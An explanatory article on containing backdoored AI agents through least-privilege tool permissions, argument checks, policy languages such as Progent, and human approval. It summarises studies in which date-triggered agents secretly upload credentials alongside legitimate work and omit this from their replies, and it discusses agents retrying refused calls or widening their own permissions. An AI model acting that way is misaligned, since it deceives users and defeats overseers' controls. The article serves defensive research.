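# Least-privilege tool permissions and human approval as containment for backdoored AI agents

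## What does a backdoored agent do when its trigger appears, and why limit its actions?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as a file reader or a payment service. It reads each result before calling the next tool, and continues until the task is done. The company that runs an agent often did not train its model. It may have downloaded the weights, the numbers that determine the model's behavior, from a public repository where anyone can upload a model. Whoever trained those weights could have given the model a backdoor, which is behavior that appears only when a trigger is present. The trigger can be a phrase, a date or some other circumstance, and the harmful action that follows is called the payload. A chatbot's payload is harmful text, but an agent's can be a payment, a deleted database or a copy of the company's passwords sent to an outside server.

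Some defenses are meant to find the backdoor, or train it out of the weights, before the model is used. Containment is a safeguard in case those defenses fail. It limits what the agent can do once the trigger appears, even if nobody has detected the trigger. The agent gets only the permissions required for its current task, a principle called least privilege, and a person has to approve the actions with the largest consequences.

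The idea is decades older than language models. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* defined "confinement" as letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring that it cannot release them. A downloaded model is also a borrowed program, and it is harder to inspect because nobody can read its weights the way an engineer reads source code.

### One step of the loop

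Suppose a company's accounts department uses an agent to pay approved supplier invoices and email the summary totals to the company's auditor, as its instructions specify. The agent has five tools: `read_inbox` and `read_file` fetch information, `send_email` sends email, `pay_invoice` pays invoices, and `run_shell` runs any command on the computer where the agent works. The instructions don't obviously require `run_shell`, but someone left it in because a general-purpose tool is convenient.

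The model itself can do none of these things. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains to Claude developers that the model only emits a structured request, known as a tool call, and other software runs the operation. The software around the model is called the harness. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) defines a harness as the scaffolding around a model, including the loop, the tools, context management and the guardrails. Google Cloud's *What is an agent harness?* puts more emphasis on execution, describing how the harness runs the tool and returns the result to the model. Execution is what matters for security, because software that runs a call can also block it.

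One payment goes like this:

1. The harness sends the model the conversation so far, together with the list of tools and the arguments that each one accepts.
2. The model returns a tool call: the name `pay_invoice`, with values for the supplier, the amount and the bank account.
3. The harness reads the call. No money has moved yet. The harness can now run the call, refuse it, or hold it until a person decides.
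4. If the harness runs the call, it contacts the payment service with the company's credentials, and the payment happens.
5. The harness adds the outcome to the conversation (a receipt, or an error message if it refused) and sends everything back to the model, which emits another call or a final reply.

The harness can refuse a tool call at step 3, but this step doesn't exist for some tools that run on the model provider's own servers. Anthropic runs web searches, web page fetches and code execution this way, and the operation has usually finished by the time the customer's application receives a record of it. A company using such a tool has to decide earlier, when it chooses whether to switch the tool on.

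### What SilentCall did

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024) reported in *BadAgent* what they believed to be the first demonstration of backdoors in agents. They fine-tuned three open models, which then carried out attacker-chosen operations in at least 85% of triggered cases on operating-system, web-browsing and shopping tasks. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (September 2026) built the kind of backdoor that a dishonest publisher of open models could ship, and gave a much more detailed picture of what a triggered agent does.

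Their agents did software-engineering work by running shell commands. The trigger was the calendar. A harness often puts the date in the standing instructions that it gives the model, and the backdoor lay dormant until the year in those instructions was 2026. From then on the agent emitted the command that the user's task required and, next to it, a command that uploaded the user's credentials to a storage location on the internet. (The location did not exist, and the researchers ran nothing against a real system.)

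Pallakonda and colleagues tested six backdoored versions of two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They gave each version 1,000 requests with the trigger and 1,000 that differed only in the year. The agents emitted the upload command in 99.6% to 99.9% of the triggered requests. They did so in at most 0.6% of the untriggered ones, and one version never did, so a company testing the agent in 2025 would rarely or never have seen the command. The agents also did their ordinary work well, emitting the right tool call for 88.0% to 89.7% of the untriggered requests, compared with 87.5% to 87.7% for models the researchers had trained only on clean conversations.

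The agents almost never mentioned the upload in their replies. No reply mentioned it at the most predictable setting, where the model always picks the likeliest next token, and fewer than 0.4% did at every higher level of randomness the researchers tried. The researchers searched the replies for the payload's text and checked the hits by hand, which could miss a loose paraphrase. The original model, before any of this training, mentioned the upload in over 90% of its replies when shown the same call and its result. The agents therefore learned to leave the upload out, and a user who reads only their account of the work will almost never find out about it.

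In 95% to 97% of the cases where the backdoor fired, the agent also made the legitimate call that the user had asked for. This makes the harmful upload easier to mistake for part of the job than if it had been the only response to a request to run some tests. Pallakonda and colleagues expect users of such agents to review each call at first, then switch to automatic approval as they see more correct results, but they offer this as a scenario and did not measure it.

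A comparable backdoor in the accounts agent might make the model return a correct `pay_invoice` call along with a `run_shell` call that uploads the file with the company's bank credentials. The supplier still gets its money, the auditor gets the right totals, and the agent's closing message lists the invoices it paid, so the only trace of the upload is in the tool calls. Because each call has its own name and arguments, the harness can run the payment and refuse the upload. It can't do this if it accepts or rejects the two calls as a single item, or if one approval prompt covers both.

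These results come from two sizes of one model family, with one trigger and one payload, and Pallakonda and colleagues caution that larger models and other payloads may behave differently. The payload was a fixed command, which is easier to recognize than one that varies. The figures show how reliable such a backdoor can be, but not how many published models have one.

### Why the defender need not know the trigger

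A backdoor like this one is hard to find before it fires. Pallakonda and colleagues chose a date as the trigger because it was simple, and they note that a region, an account or a topic could also serve. Ordinary testing does not help much, because benchmarks measure average behavior and the backdoor changes behavior only under its trigger. Averaged over 18 benchmarks, the backdoored 8-billion-parameter models scored within a point of the original. The smaller backdoored models scored about six points lower, but a user without a clean version for comparison cannot trace such a loss to a backdoor. Benchmarks for safety and factual accuracy were no better at distinguishing backdoored models from clean ones, and on one of them the backdoored models scored higher. Filtering the model's input also fails, because nobody would think to remove today's date without already knowing that it is the trigger.

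Containment does not require finding the trigger. The payload does damage only if something changes outside the model, such as when a file leaves the company or money leaves an account. To make such a change, the model has to emit a tool call and the harness has to run it. The harness can check what the call would do before running it. An upload of a credentials file has the same tool name, arguments and destination whatever set it off, so a rule that refuses the upload works equally well against a date, a phrase or a trigger that no researcher has thought of. In SilentCall, Pallakonda and colleagues write, "The call has to be emitted to do harm." They use this premise to support a runtime monitor, a separate model that screens each call. The premise also supports fixed permissions and narrow credentials, but SilentCall did not test those controls.

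The company can therefore ask which actions the job requires, a short list for the accounts agent, instead of what might set the model off. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended the same starting point for all protection mechanisms. They wrote that access decisions should rest on permission rather than exclusion, so that a program has no access by default and the rules state when it gets some. A company that lists permitted actions doesn't have to foresee the payload, as it would if it listed forbidden ones.

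A refused action also leaves a record. Since the agent's replies don't mention the payload, a log entry for a refused upload may be the company's first sign that something is wrong with its model.

### Where the argument stops

Containment depends on a harness that the attacker cannot influence. Security engineers call the part of a system with this property the trusted computing base. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes a growing line of work that treats the model as untrusted and enforces limits outside it. The paper favors ordinary code over a model's own judgment for enforcement because a probabilistic gatekeeper might correctly deny unauthorized access 99% of the time, and an attacker can exploit the remaining 1%. Training a model never to do something also gives only a probabilistic guarantee that depends on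 the input. That guarantee is even weaker for a backdoored model, because the attacker chose the input on which it fails.

If the accounts agent's `run_shell` operates with the same rights as the harness, a single permitted command could rewrite the harness's rules or read its bank credentials, and the company could no longer trust the harness. The rules therefore have to be stored where the agent's tools cannot reach them. Files that come with the model need as much suspicion as its weights. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026), an input-side defense against prompt injection had no measurable effect on a backdoor planted in the template that formats a conversation for the model.

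The harness also has to check every action and determine what that action would do. *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles*, a web page on the 1975 article, describes the first requirement, complete mediation, as the core of access control today. The second is harder to meet with agents. Christodorescu and colleagues warn that enforcement at the level of tool calls can leave gaps, giving the example of agents that operate a web browser through clicks and keystrokes. A rule about clicks is nearly meaningless because, at that level, a click that turns a page looks the same as one that buys a car. `run_shell` has a milder form of this problem because one tool name covers every command the computer can run.

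A backdoored agent can do some harm without making a forbidden tool call. *BackdoorAgent* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of attacks on four kinds of agent. (It uses "backdoor" broadly, for triggers planted in an agent's memory or in a tool's output as well as in its weights.) In its question-answering task, the attacker wants the agent to give a wrong answer in fluent prose, which permission rules can't block. The coding task includes deleting a database, which a rule can block. The web task includes buying the wrong item, which is harder to block because the agent uses the same tool to buy the right one. The accounts agent could do similar damage by using a permitted tool to send a false total to the auditor's correct address. Data theft can also fit inside permitted actions. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026), a backdoored agent sent out stored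 user information in what looked like ordinary search requests.

### Backdoors and prompt injection

Most tests of permission controls have used a different attack, prompt injection, in which the model's weights are sound. As *CapLite* (2026) explains, an attacker can plant instructions in material the agent consults, such as an email or a website, and the agent may then follow them instead of its user's request. A backdoor needs no hostile content; in SilentCall, the date was enough. According to the OECD's catalogue of AI policies, the taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST covers supply-chain attacks, which include tampered models, separately from prompt injection. Zhang and Pei observe that earlier security research on agents dealt mainly with attacks on clean models. That research still bears on backdoors, because in both cases the harness receives a tool call that the user did not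 want. If a control looks only at the call, a good result against injected instructions is fair evidence that it would also stop a backdoor's payload. Other controls use information that a backdoor does not supply. *AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tested a least-privilege guard against attacker-controlled content. Among other things, the guard tracks how trustworthy the sources are, a clue that may be missing when a date triggers the payload. Several other defenses enforce a program or policy that, as *CapLite* points out, the agent's own model wrote, and those rules are suspect if the model has a backdoor.

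### Four controls

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) defines least privilege for agents as holding only the minimum permissions for the current task and losing them, or having them narrowed, when the task ends. Four controls put this into practice, listed here in the order a tool call from the accounts agent might reach them.

- An allowlist names the tools, values or destinations that the agent may use and refuses everything else, so the company could simply leave `run_shell` off it.
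- An argument check tests the values inside a call before the call runs, for instance whether the bank account in a `pay_invoice` call matches the one on file for that supplier.
- An approval prompt holds a call until a person allows or denies it, which the company might require for any payment above a set amount.
- A scoped credential is a key that the receiving service honors only for stated operations, resources and times, so the payment service can turn down a transfer to an unknown account even when the harness has let the call through.

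## How do allowlists and argument checks stop a harmful tool call?

The harness applies allowlists and argument checks after the model makes a tool call and before the requested operation runs. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* and argue that a company should authorize each action at this point instead of trusting the agent broadly when it starts up. A valid key only establishes which agent is calling. The harness needs the call itself to check whether the user's task covers a particular payment.

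### From tool call to decision

Suppose the accounts agent emits a `send_email` call. The harness first parses the model's output into a tool name and named arguments. If the output doesn't parse, nothing runs. The harness then looks up the name in its allowlist and must refuse any tool that isn't there. Leaving `run_shell` out of the tool descriptions that the model receives would give a sound model little reason to call it, but a backdoored model may have learned the name in training and can emit it anyway.

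If the tool is on the list, the harness checks the call's arguments against the tool's schema, which lists the arguments the tool accepts and their types. The schema for `send_email` might require a recipient, a subject and a body, all text. Validation catches a missing recipient or a number where text belongs, but it accepts any well-formed email address, including an attacker's.

Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Claws in Plain Sight*, distinguish syntactic validity (the call fits the tool's interface) from semantic authorization (the task permits that operation with that information). They had five models draft a product offer using an invented customer's profile. In 90 sessions, the prompt restricted the use of the customer's age, gender, income and occupation. Most of these prompts also contained a planted memo claiming that the offer required these details. In 40 of those sessions,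 the model copied at least one of them into the tool call. The tool had fields for all four, so a schema check would not have rejected them.

The harness therefore needs rules about values as well as types, such as a rule that the recipient must be the auditor's address. After testing the values, it allows the call, denies it or asks a person. *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark of prompt injection against agents, includes a working defense of this kind. Its fixed rules sort each call into allow, review or block based on the tool name, the arguments, the session state and other factors.

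When several rules apply to one call and disagree, the harness has to follow the strictest. It also has to execute exactly the values it checked. Dong and colleagues designed a monitor that does both. A block overrides a request for confirmation, which overrides a permission. A person's confirmation is tied to a digital fingerprint of the whole call, so changing any argument cancels the confirmation. They have tested the monitor on only 12 synthetic sessions, where it blocked all 21 prohibited calls and ran the three permitted ones.

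### Progent's rules

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, developed a policy language for these checks. A Progent policy is a list of rules, and each rule has four parts:

- an effect, either allow or forbid;
- the name of one tool;
- conditions on the tool's arguments;
- a fallback, which determines what happens instead when the call does not run.

A condition can compare an argument with a fixed value, check whether it is in a list, measure a list's length, pick out one element, or match text against a pattern. Conditions can be combined with "and", "or" and "not".

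When a call arrives, Progent collects the rules for that tool and puts the forbid rules first. It then works down the list until it reaches a rule whose conditions hold, and that rule settles the matter. If no rule's conditions hold, Progent blocks the call. For a tool *t* called with values *v*, this amounts to:

*t*(*v*) runs ⟺ no forbid rule for *t* matches *v*, and at least one allow rule for *t* matches *v*.

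Rules within one policy have no other order of priority. Policies are ranked when several parties each write one, for example when a company sets rules for every task and a developer adds more. Progent checks the highest policy first and moves to the next one only if the first neither allows nor forbids the call. A lower policy can't reverse a higher one's decision, so a company-wide rule allowing `run_shell` would override any narrower rule beneath it. But a lower policy may allow calls that the top policy leaves undecided, so the procedure does not guarantee Shi and colleagues' claim that the layers together allow nothing beyond what the top policy allows.

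The fallback can end the agent's run, let the user decide, or return an error message to the model. The check doesn't use a language model, so the same call under the same policy always gets the same result.

The policy can change during a task. Progent accepts a new policy automatically only if it allows no call that the old one refused. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares the two policies. Any other change counts as an expansion and needs approval. In the experiments, a language model wrote most of the rules, which raises the separate question of who should decide them.

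### Three payloads against one policy

This example policy for the accounts agent uses a simplified version of Progent's notation. The `pay_invoice` tool here also takes an invoice number.

```
allow   read_inbox
allow   read_file    when path matches "^/accounts/invoices/"
allow   send_email   when to == "totals@auditor.example"
allow   pay_invoice  when supplier == "Northgate Paper"
                     and account == "40718822"
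forbid  pay_invoice  when amount > 5000
                     fallback: request user inspection
```

The company would add one `allow pay_invoice` rule for each supplier, with the account number from its own records. The last rule sends any payment above 5,000 to a person. Because forbid rules come first, this happens even if the account number is wrong, so the person may have to review a payment that would otherwise have failed automatically. A more carefully designed harness would ask the person only after the call had passed every other check.

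Now suppose that the model has a backdoor and the trigger appears.

Suppose the agent emits the `run_shell` upload from the earlier example alongside a correct payment. Progent blocks the upload without inspecting the command, because no rule covers `run_shell`, and lets the payment through. This payload is the easiest to stop because the job doesn't require that tool.

An argument check can limit `send_email` to the auditor's address. If the agent then tries to email the suppliers' bank details to a stranger, the call fails, even though the tool is on the allowlist and the arguments fit the schema. An allowlist of tools alone would have let the call through, and removing `send_email` would also have blocked the report to the auditor. Shi and colleagues used AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents under prompt injection, to compare Progent, which also checks arguments, with a defense that removes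 whole tools and ignores arguments. With the tool-removal defense, agents completed fewer legitimate tasks and more attacks succeeded.

The agent pays Northgate Paper 1,800 for a genuine invoice that it already paid this morning. The policy allows the payment because the supplier, account and amount are all correct. The harness needs a record of the earlier payment to refuse this one.

A rule that uses such a memory is called stateful. Here the harness could keep a list of paid invoice numbers and refuse any number already on it. The list must not come from the conversation, because the model writes part of the conversation and could misreport its actions. *LEANGUARD* (2026) checks each call against a journal of earlier events and a snapshot of the service's own records, and it does not accept text in tool outputs as evidence. It also blocks the call if the check hits an error.

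*Sapien* (2026) applies the same idea to whole sequences. Its policies describe permitted sequences of tool calls, and a new call runs only if it and the calls before it could be the beginning of one. A policy can also carry a value from one step to a later one. For example, the company could require the account number in a payment to match the one a supplier database lookup returned two steps earlier. This check would replace the long list of suppliers in the policy above.

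*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) moves the check into the model's text generation, so that the model can only produce calls that satisfy the constraints. This requires control over the generation process, which a company has when it runs downloaded weights on its own machines but often lacks when it rents a model through an online service.

Progent's own rules check each call without considering earlier ones. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) observes that developers can add memory to such rules with enough custom code, but each application then has its own version, which is hard to audit or reuse. If a triggered agent emits the same payment twice in one step, the harness must also record the first before checking the second, or both will pass.

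Limits on totals also require memory of earlier calls. A cap of 5,000 per payment would not stop fifty payments of 4,900, but a daily limit on the total would. Surapani and colleagues name "aggregation bounds", limits on what many individually authorized actions add up to, as one of the two main gaps in existing systems.

### Matching paths, addresses and commands

The `read_file` rule in the policy above is flawed because it compares only the text of the path. A path that begins with the invoices folder can still lead outside it, either through steps back up to a parent folder or through a symbolic link, an entry that points to another place on the disk. The harness should first work out which file the path leads to and then compare that location with the permitted folder. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) describes a check of this type that uses permission tokens.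 The runtime issues the tokens before it calls the model, never shows them to the model, and verifies them against the path in the model's tool call.

Other arguments need similar care:

- For a web address, the harness should extract the name of the server and compare the whole name, because an unrelated address can contain or end with the same letters as an approved one.
- A recipient field may accept a list, so the rule has to cover every entry. It also has to cover copy fields, if the tool has them.
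- An amount can arrive as text instead of a number, and the harness should convert it before comparing it with a limit.

In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) built an environment with 13 tasks and 12 tools to compare four increasingly strict checks. The first was an allowlist of tools. The second added simple argument rules, and the third hardened those rules against disguised values. The fourth permitted only the actions that the current task required and restricted where confidential data could go.

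The first test ran each check against 33 attack variants that would have succeeded with no check in place. The second used a simulated hostile model, a program that always follows the attacker and tries every variant. The third put two real models, the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, through 156 prompt-injection episodes for each check.

| Check | Variants admitted, of 33 | Attacks that succeeded, simulated hostile model | Attacks that succeeded, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Attacks that succeeded, Qwen2.5-7B |
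|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 100% | 66% | 86% |
| Tool allowlist | 27 | 92% | 42% | 67% |
| Simple argument rules | 18 | 92% | 10% | 21% |
| Hardened argument rules | 6 | 62% | 9% | 22% |
| Task-specific permissions | 1 | 23% | 1% | 8% |

The simple and hardened rules performed almost identically with the real models, where the injected instructions were fixed and did not try different ways of writing the same value. The hardened rules were clearly better against the simulated hostile model, which did try different ways. A company that tests its rules only with standard attacks could therefore miss a weak check.

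The allowlist alone did poorly throughout because most of the attacks used tools the agent was supposed to have. With the 7-billion-parameter model, every attack that got past the strictest check came from one task, in which the agent used a permitted tool to write a false status report that no additional argument checking would catch.

Missing rules increased harm in the simulation. Aljumaily and colleagues scored harm from 0 to 10 according to the worst action that ran. The hostile model averaged 0.69 under the strictest policy with all its rules in place, and 1.62 when each rule had a one-in-five chance of being missing.

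Strict checks prevented little legitimate work in these tests. The larger Qwen model completed 99% of its ordinary tasks both without a check and with the strictest one. The smaller model's completion rate rose from 50% to 71% because the check blocked unauthorized calls the model had been making by mistake. *TACT-Bench* (2026) tests tool-using agents in conversations with manipulative users. In its tests, fixed rules for each tool blocked none of the 116 calls needed for authorized work, but only 27 of those calls reached a rule. Both sets of tasks were small and known in advance, so the rules had to handle few unexpected cases.

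### When the permitted tool is an interpreter

The accounts agent can do without `run_shell`, but a software-engineering agent usually can't. In SilentCall, the agents did all their legitimate work by running shell commands, and they sent out the credentials through the same tool. An allowlist of tools would have had to allow both the test run and the theft or block both.

The next step is an argument check on the command. A list of exact commands would be safe but hard to maintain. The legitimate calls that Pallakonda and colleagues used to evaluate their monitor included thousands of different commands, and a new task would bring more. Permitting programs by name, for example any command that starts with `python`, would be easier to maintain but less safe.

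A rule that lets the agent start Python permits almost anything, because Python is an interpreter, a program that runs whatever other program it receives. Through it, the agent can read any file that its account can read, open network connections and launch further programs. The harness could try to inspect the code before running it, but no rule can determine in general what an arbitrary program will do. The shell is also an interpreter, and it accepts several commands on one line, so a rule that checks only the first program's name can miss the rest. Aljumaily and colleagues included this disguise in their attack variants.

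Some legitimate tasks involve running code that nobody has reviewed. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) describes a user who asks an agent to look up a program's installation instructions and follow them. Any rule that allows the installation will also allow an installation script that does something harmful.

Permissions that look narrow can combine to let an agent run arbitrary code. Suppose a coding agent may edit files in one project folder and run that project's tests. Because tests are programs, the agent can write any code it likes into a test file and then run it, even though its permissions don't mention Python or a shell. Build scripts create the same problem. A company has to review such permissions together, since neither one is dangerous alone.

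The best remedy is to replace the general tool with specific ones, as `pay_invoice` replaces a shell command that contacts the bank. Each specific tool has a few arguments with known meanings, so rules about those arguments work. If the job needs an interpreter, the company should assume that the agent can do everything the interpreter's account can do, and restrict the account instead of relying on argument rules. *Kairos* (2026) takes this approach with agents that may execute arbitrary code. It isolates the agent so that its actions have no outside effect unless a monitor it can't reach releases them. Isolation alone isn't enough, because a program inside the isolated environment can still misuse the access it has there.

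The check also has to cover the interpreter. Progent can run as part of the harness or as a proxy that relays calls between the agent and its external tools. The proxy requires no changes to the agent's code, but calls to tools built into the agent product don't pass through it. If the shell is one of those tools, the proxy can't check shell calls, which are the most important ones to check.

### What happens after a refusal

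In Progent's experiments, a refused call returned an error message that gave the reason and added, "Please try other tools or arguments and continue to finish the user task". This works well when the model is sound but an injected instruction has misled it. In one of the paper's examples, the agent tries to forward the user's inbox to an attacker, is refused, and goes back to posting the summary the user wanted. In *LEANGUARD* and *TACT-Bench*, the refusal likewise identifies the rule the agent broke and includes a hint about what to do instead.

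The same message is riskier when the weights are suspect, because it describes the boundary to a model that may be trying to cross it. A fixed rule blocks an identical call every time, but a model that keeps changing the call may find a gap in the rules if one exists. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated an attacker who made up to 25 attempts per campaign and remembered which ones had failed. The attacker succeeded in 85% of campaigns against the simple argument rules, 31% against the hardened rules and 8% against the task-specific permissions.

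A company that doubts its model can use Progent's other fallbacks, which end the run or notify a person. Doing this at every refusal would also interrupt sound models, because they make unauthorized calls too. The smaller Qwen model made such calls in 40% of its runs with no attack and no check. It makes more sense to match the response to the refused call. A payment with a mistyped account number may be worth retrying, but the accounts agent has no legitimate reason to call `run_shell`, so one such call justifies stopping it. Leaving the rule's details out of the error message and recording the full explanation only in the company's log would also give a hostile model less information for evading the rule.

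We don't know how a backdoored agent would respond to a refused tool call. A model trained to emit one fixed command, as the SilentCall agents were, might carry on with the user's task, but a publisher could presumably train one to keep trying.

### Do prompt-injection results apply to backdoors?

The largest set of results for argument rules comes from Progent, and all of them concern prompt injection. The AgentDojo benchmark gives agents banking, travel, messaging and office tasks, and plants hostile instructions in the content their tools return. With agents running on GPT-4o, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. On the Agent Security Bench, which has ten scenarios, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues report that agents completed about as many legitimate tasks with Progent as without it.

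In the tests behind these figures, GPT-4o also wrote the task policies, and the researchers automatically approved every request to expand a policy, to represent a careless user. When a careful person reviewed the policies instead, no AgentDojo attack succeeded. Hand-written rules also stopped every attack on the Agent Security Bench, where most of the remaining failures had involved hostile tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. With Claude Sonnet 4, which resists injection better, the attack success rate on AgentDojo fell from 6.8% to 0.5%.

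The setup was lenient in another respect, because Shi and colleagues excluded two AgentDojo attacks that persuade the agent to book a different but legitimate hotel. They considered these attacks outside Progent's scope, since the booking stays within the permissions the task needs.

A fixed rule's result depends only on the call, so the rule works equally well whether a backdoor or an injected instruction caused the call. Published attack success rates carry over less directly because they combine how often the model emits a harmful call with how often the check lets it through, and only the second rate measures the check. On AgentDojo, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, so it let through about 2.5% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The agents in SilentCall emitted their payload almost every time the trigger appeared. If a backdoored agent attempted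 AgentDojo's mix of harmful actions that often, a figure near 2.5% would be a better guess for its success rate than 1.0%.

Even that number doesn't reliably predict whether a policy will stop a particular backdoor, because a benchmark averages over many attacks, while whoever trains a backdoor chooses the payload. That payload will fail every time if the policy refuses it and succeed whenever the trigger appears if the policy permits it. In the threat model of Pallakonda and colleagues, however, the attacker publishes the model but doesn't control the systems where customers run it, so a payload trained in advance may call a tool that the customer has removed. A backdoor that adapts to the available tools would be harder to contain this way, but none of these studies tested one.

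Some defenses against prompt injection offer little protection against a backdoored model. Kim and colleagues split an agent into a trusted part, which holds the powerful tools, and an untrusted part, which handles outside content. No attack succeeded on either of their benchmarks. But their design assumes that attacks arrive in outside content, and they leave supply-chain attacks out of scope. A backdoor with a date trigger could fire inside the trusted part, where it would have access to the powerful tools. Progent's figures also don't apply if the backdoored model writes its own policy.

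Most of this research assumes that the model is not hostile. Progent assumes that the attacker cannot change the agent's model. *Kairos* makes a similar assumption, and *Agentao* (2026), a harness built around permission policies, treats the model as unreliable but not malicious. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) instead treats the language model as the adversary and trusts only the monitor, provided that the model can act only through it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recommends external permission checks like Progent's, and policies that the agent cannot alter, to protect against models with hidden flaws.

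No study has yet tested allowlists or argument checks against a model with a backdoor in its weights. Aljumaily and colleagues came closest, but their simulated hostile model was a scripted program. Pallakonda and colleagues used real backdoored models but tested a learned monitor instead of fixed rules. Zhang and Pei also used real backdoored models, which got past two commercial-style filters in 81% to 87% of attempts. Those filters screened the text the agent retrieved but not the requests it sent, which contained the stolen data. Zhang and Pei recommend auditing the contents of outgoing calls, but they did not test how many leaks this would stop.

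## Who decides which permissions a task needs?

A rule that limits `send_email` to the auditor's address helps only if the address came from a trustworthy source. An agent's rules could come from any of five sources: the tool's provider, an administrator at the company that runs the agent, the user who assigns the task, a second model that reads the user's request, or the agent itself.

| Policy author | What it knows | What it costs | How a backdoored agent could influence it |
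|---|---|---|---|
| Tool provider | What each operation does, but not the customer's task | Little for the customer | Hardly at all, because the permissions exist before the agent runs |
| Administrator | The company's suppliers, accounts and limits, but not today's request | Staff time for each new kind of job | By asking for wider permissions |
| User | The purpose of today's task | Attention on every task | Through what it tells the user |
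| Second model | The text of the request | An extra model call per task, and some wrong policies | Through any text it passes on, or through a backdoor that both models share |
| The agent | The request and everything it has read since | Almost nothing | Completely |

Providers define permissions around their products, not the customer's task. Many web services use OAuth, a standard that lets a program act for a user without the user's password. Its permissions, called scopes, usually cover a whole kind of operation. In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who wants to send $100 to Bob, but whose bank can only ask whether the agent may make transfers. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) describe an agent that must summarize the open issues in one GitHub repository. The agent needs two read-only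 tools, but one common type of access token gives it about 40, including 16 that can make changes, in every repository the user can reach.

Third-party add-ons can also exceed what a task requires. *SkillScope* (2026) analyzed 68,312 "skills", packages that extend what an agent can do, and found 6,590 whose actions went beyond the user's task.

An administrator can set limits that fit the company, such as the list of suppliers and their bank accounts. Because these limits apply to every task, they are looser than any single task needs. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a $500 cap on each payment, which doesn't entitle the agent to pay $499 when the user asked it to pay $100. Many agents may lack even these limits. In *The Perils of Agency* (2026), an interview study of 35 developers of agent products, nine had restricted which data and tools their agents could use.

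The user knows the task's purpose but may not want to write rules for it. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 proposals for letting users set an agent's permissions. Six of them accept rules in ordinary language. In most of these six, a second model turns the user's words into the policy that the system enforces, so both the user and that model shape the policy.

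A second model can also write the whole policy from the user's request, as in a system called Conseca. If this model reads only the request, instructions hidden in an email can't reach it. But if it is the same downloaded model as the agent, or a variant of it, today's date could trigger the backdoor in both, so the company should get the second model from a different source. The company should also show it the user's own words instead of the agent's summary.

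### Why the agent must not write or widen its policy

Letting the agent write its own permission policy is risky, even though it learns the most about the task as it works. Whoever trained a backdoored model can make it write a policy that permits its malicious tool calls. The harness would then enforce the attacker's policy, and checking the model's policies before the trigger appears would not reveal this.

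Letting the agent widen someone else's policy leads to the same result in two steps. The accounts agent could start with sound rules, then report that an invoice has arrived in a compressed file and that it needs `run_shell` to open it. If the harness grants such requests automatically, the original rules protect nothing. A hostile model that narrows its own permissions can stop the work from getting done, but it can't do anything new. So Progent's distinction between narrowing and expanding a policy matters even more for a backdoored agent than for a sound one.

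Some designs protect the policy from injected text by fixing it early. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) presents CapScope, a harness for coding agents. CapScope uses a prediction of what the task will need to set a limit on permissions for the whole task, before any repository text or tool output is available. An agent that delegates work to a sub-agent proposes the sub-agent's permissions, which must fall within that limit. Setting the limit early defends well against prompt injection but not against a backdoor triggered by the date, so the prediction must not come from the suspect model.

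*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) takes the strictest approach. For each task, a human-reviewed file lists the permitted actions and resources, and the model can neither write nor expand the list. This prevents the agent from influencing its permissions, but the researchers supplied the list for every task themselves, which a company with thousands of different tasks could not easily do.

Parkinson and colleagues propose a compromise for agents whose needs change as they work. They assume that the model may be hostile. The agent starts with a small baseline of permissions and can request more, for a limited time, within an envelope that its owner has set. Each extra permission uses up part of a budget. In their example, permission to read costs 1, permission to write costs 3, and permission to administer costs 9. The price also rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination,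 by a factor of

1 / (1 − *φ*),

where *φ* is the fraction of the combination already present. One forbidden combination has three parts: untrusted input, sensitive data, and a way to send data out or change something. One part raises prices by half, two parts triple them, and the system refuses the third outright. A part stays on the session's record even after the permission expires, since the model may still have the data in its context.

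This proposal is untested, but it would require the company to split the accounts agent's job across separate sessions, because reading email from strangers, handling bank details and making payments combines all three parts. The prices are weaker protection. As Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge, a model has no inherent reason to save its budget, and a single upload that fits inside the envelope might use very little of that budget.

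### What researchers assume and what products do

Michael and Roesner classify each proposal by how the user states a policy, how the system turns that into an internal policy, and how it enforces the result. Users may state nothing, or they may use ordinary language, security labels, a menu of fixed options, structured rules or, in one system, an arbitrary program. The internal policy may be a model's prediction, a model's translation of the user's words, a fixed translation by ordinary code, or exactly what the user wrote. Enforcement ranges from hoping that the agent complies, through checks by a model or ordinary code, to asking the user about each action.

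Few of these proposals were designed to address backdoors, judging by the survey's count of their threat models (the attackers that each proposal is meant to resist). Six of the 21 proposals state no threat model. Ten of the other 15 assume a well-meaning agent that may follow injected instructions or make things up. Only GAAP covers a hostile provider, specifically one that could collect the private data that users send to its servers. All the others assume that the agent and its provider are benign.

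Some of these designs could still contain a backdoored agent, because twelve of them enforce their policies without relying on a model's judgment. The weak point is where the policy comes from, since seven proposals have a model predict at least part of it from the user's request or the context. Anyone adapting one of those seven to an untrusted agent would need to know which model makes the prediction and what input it receives.

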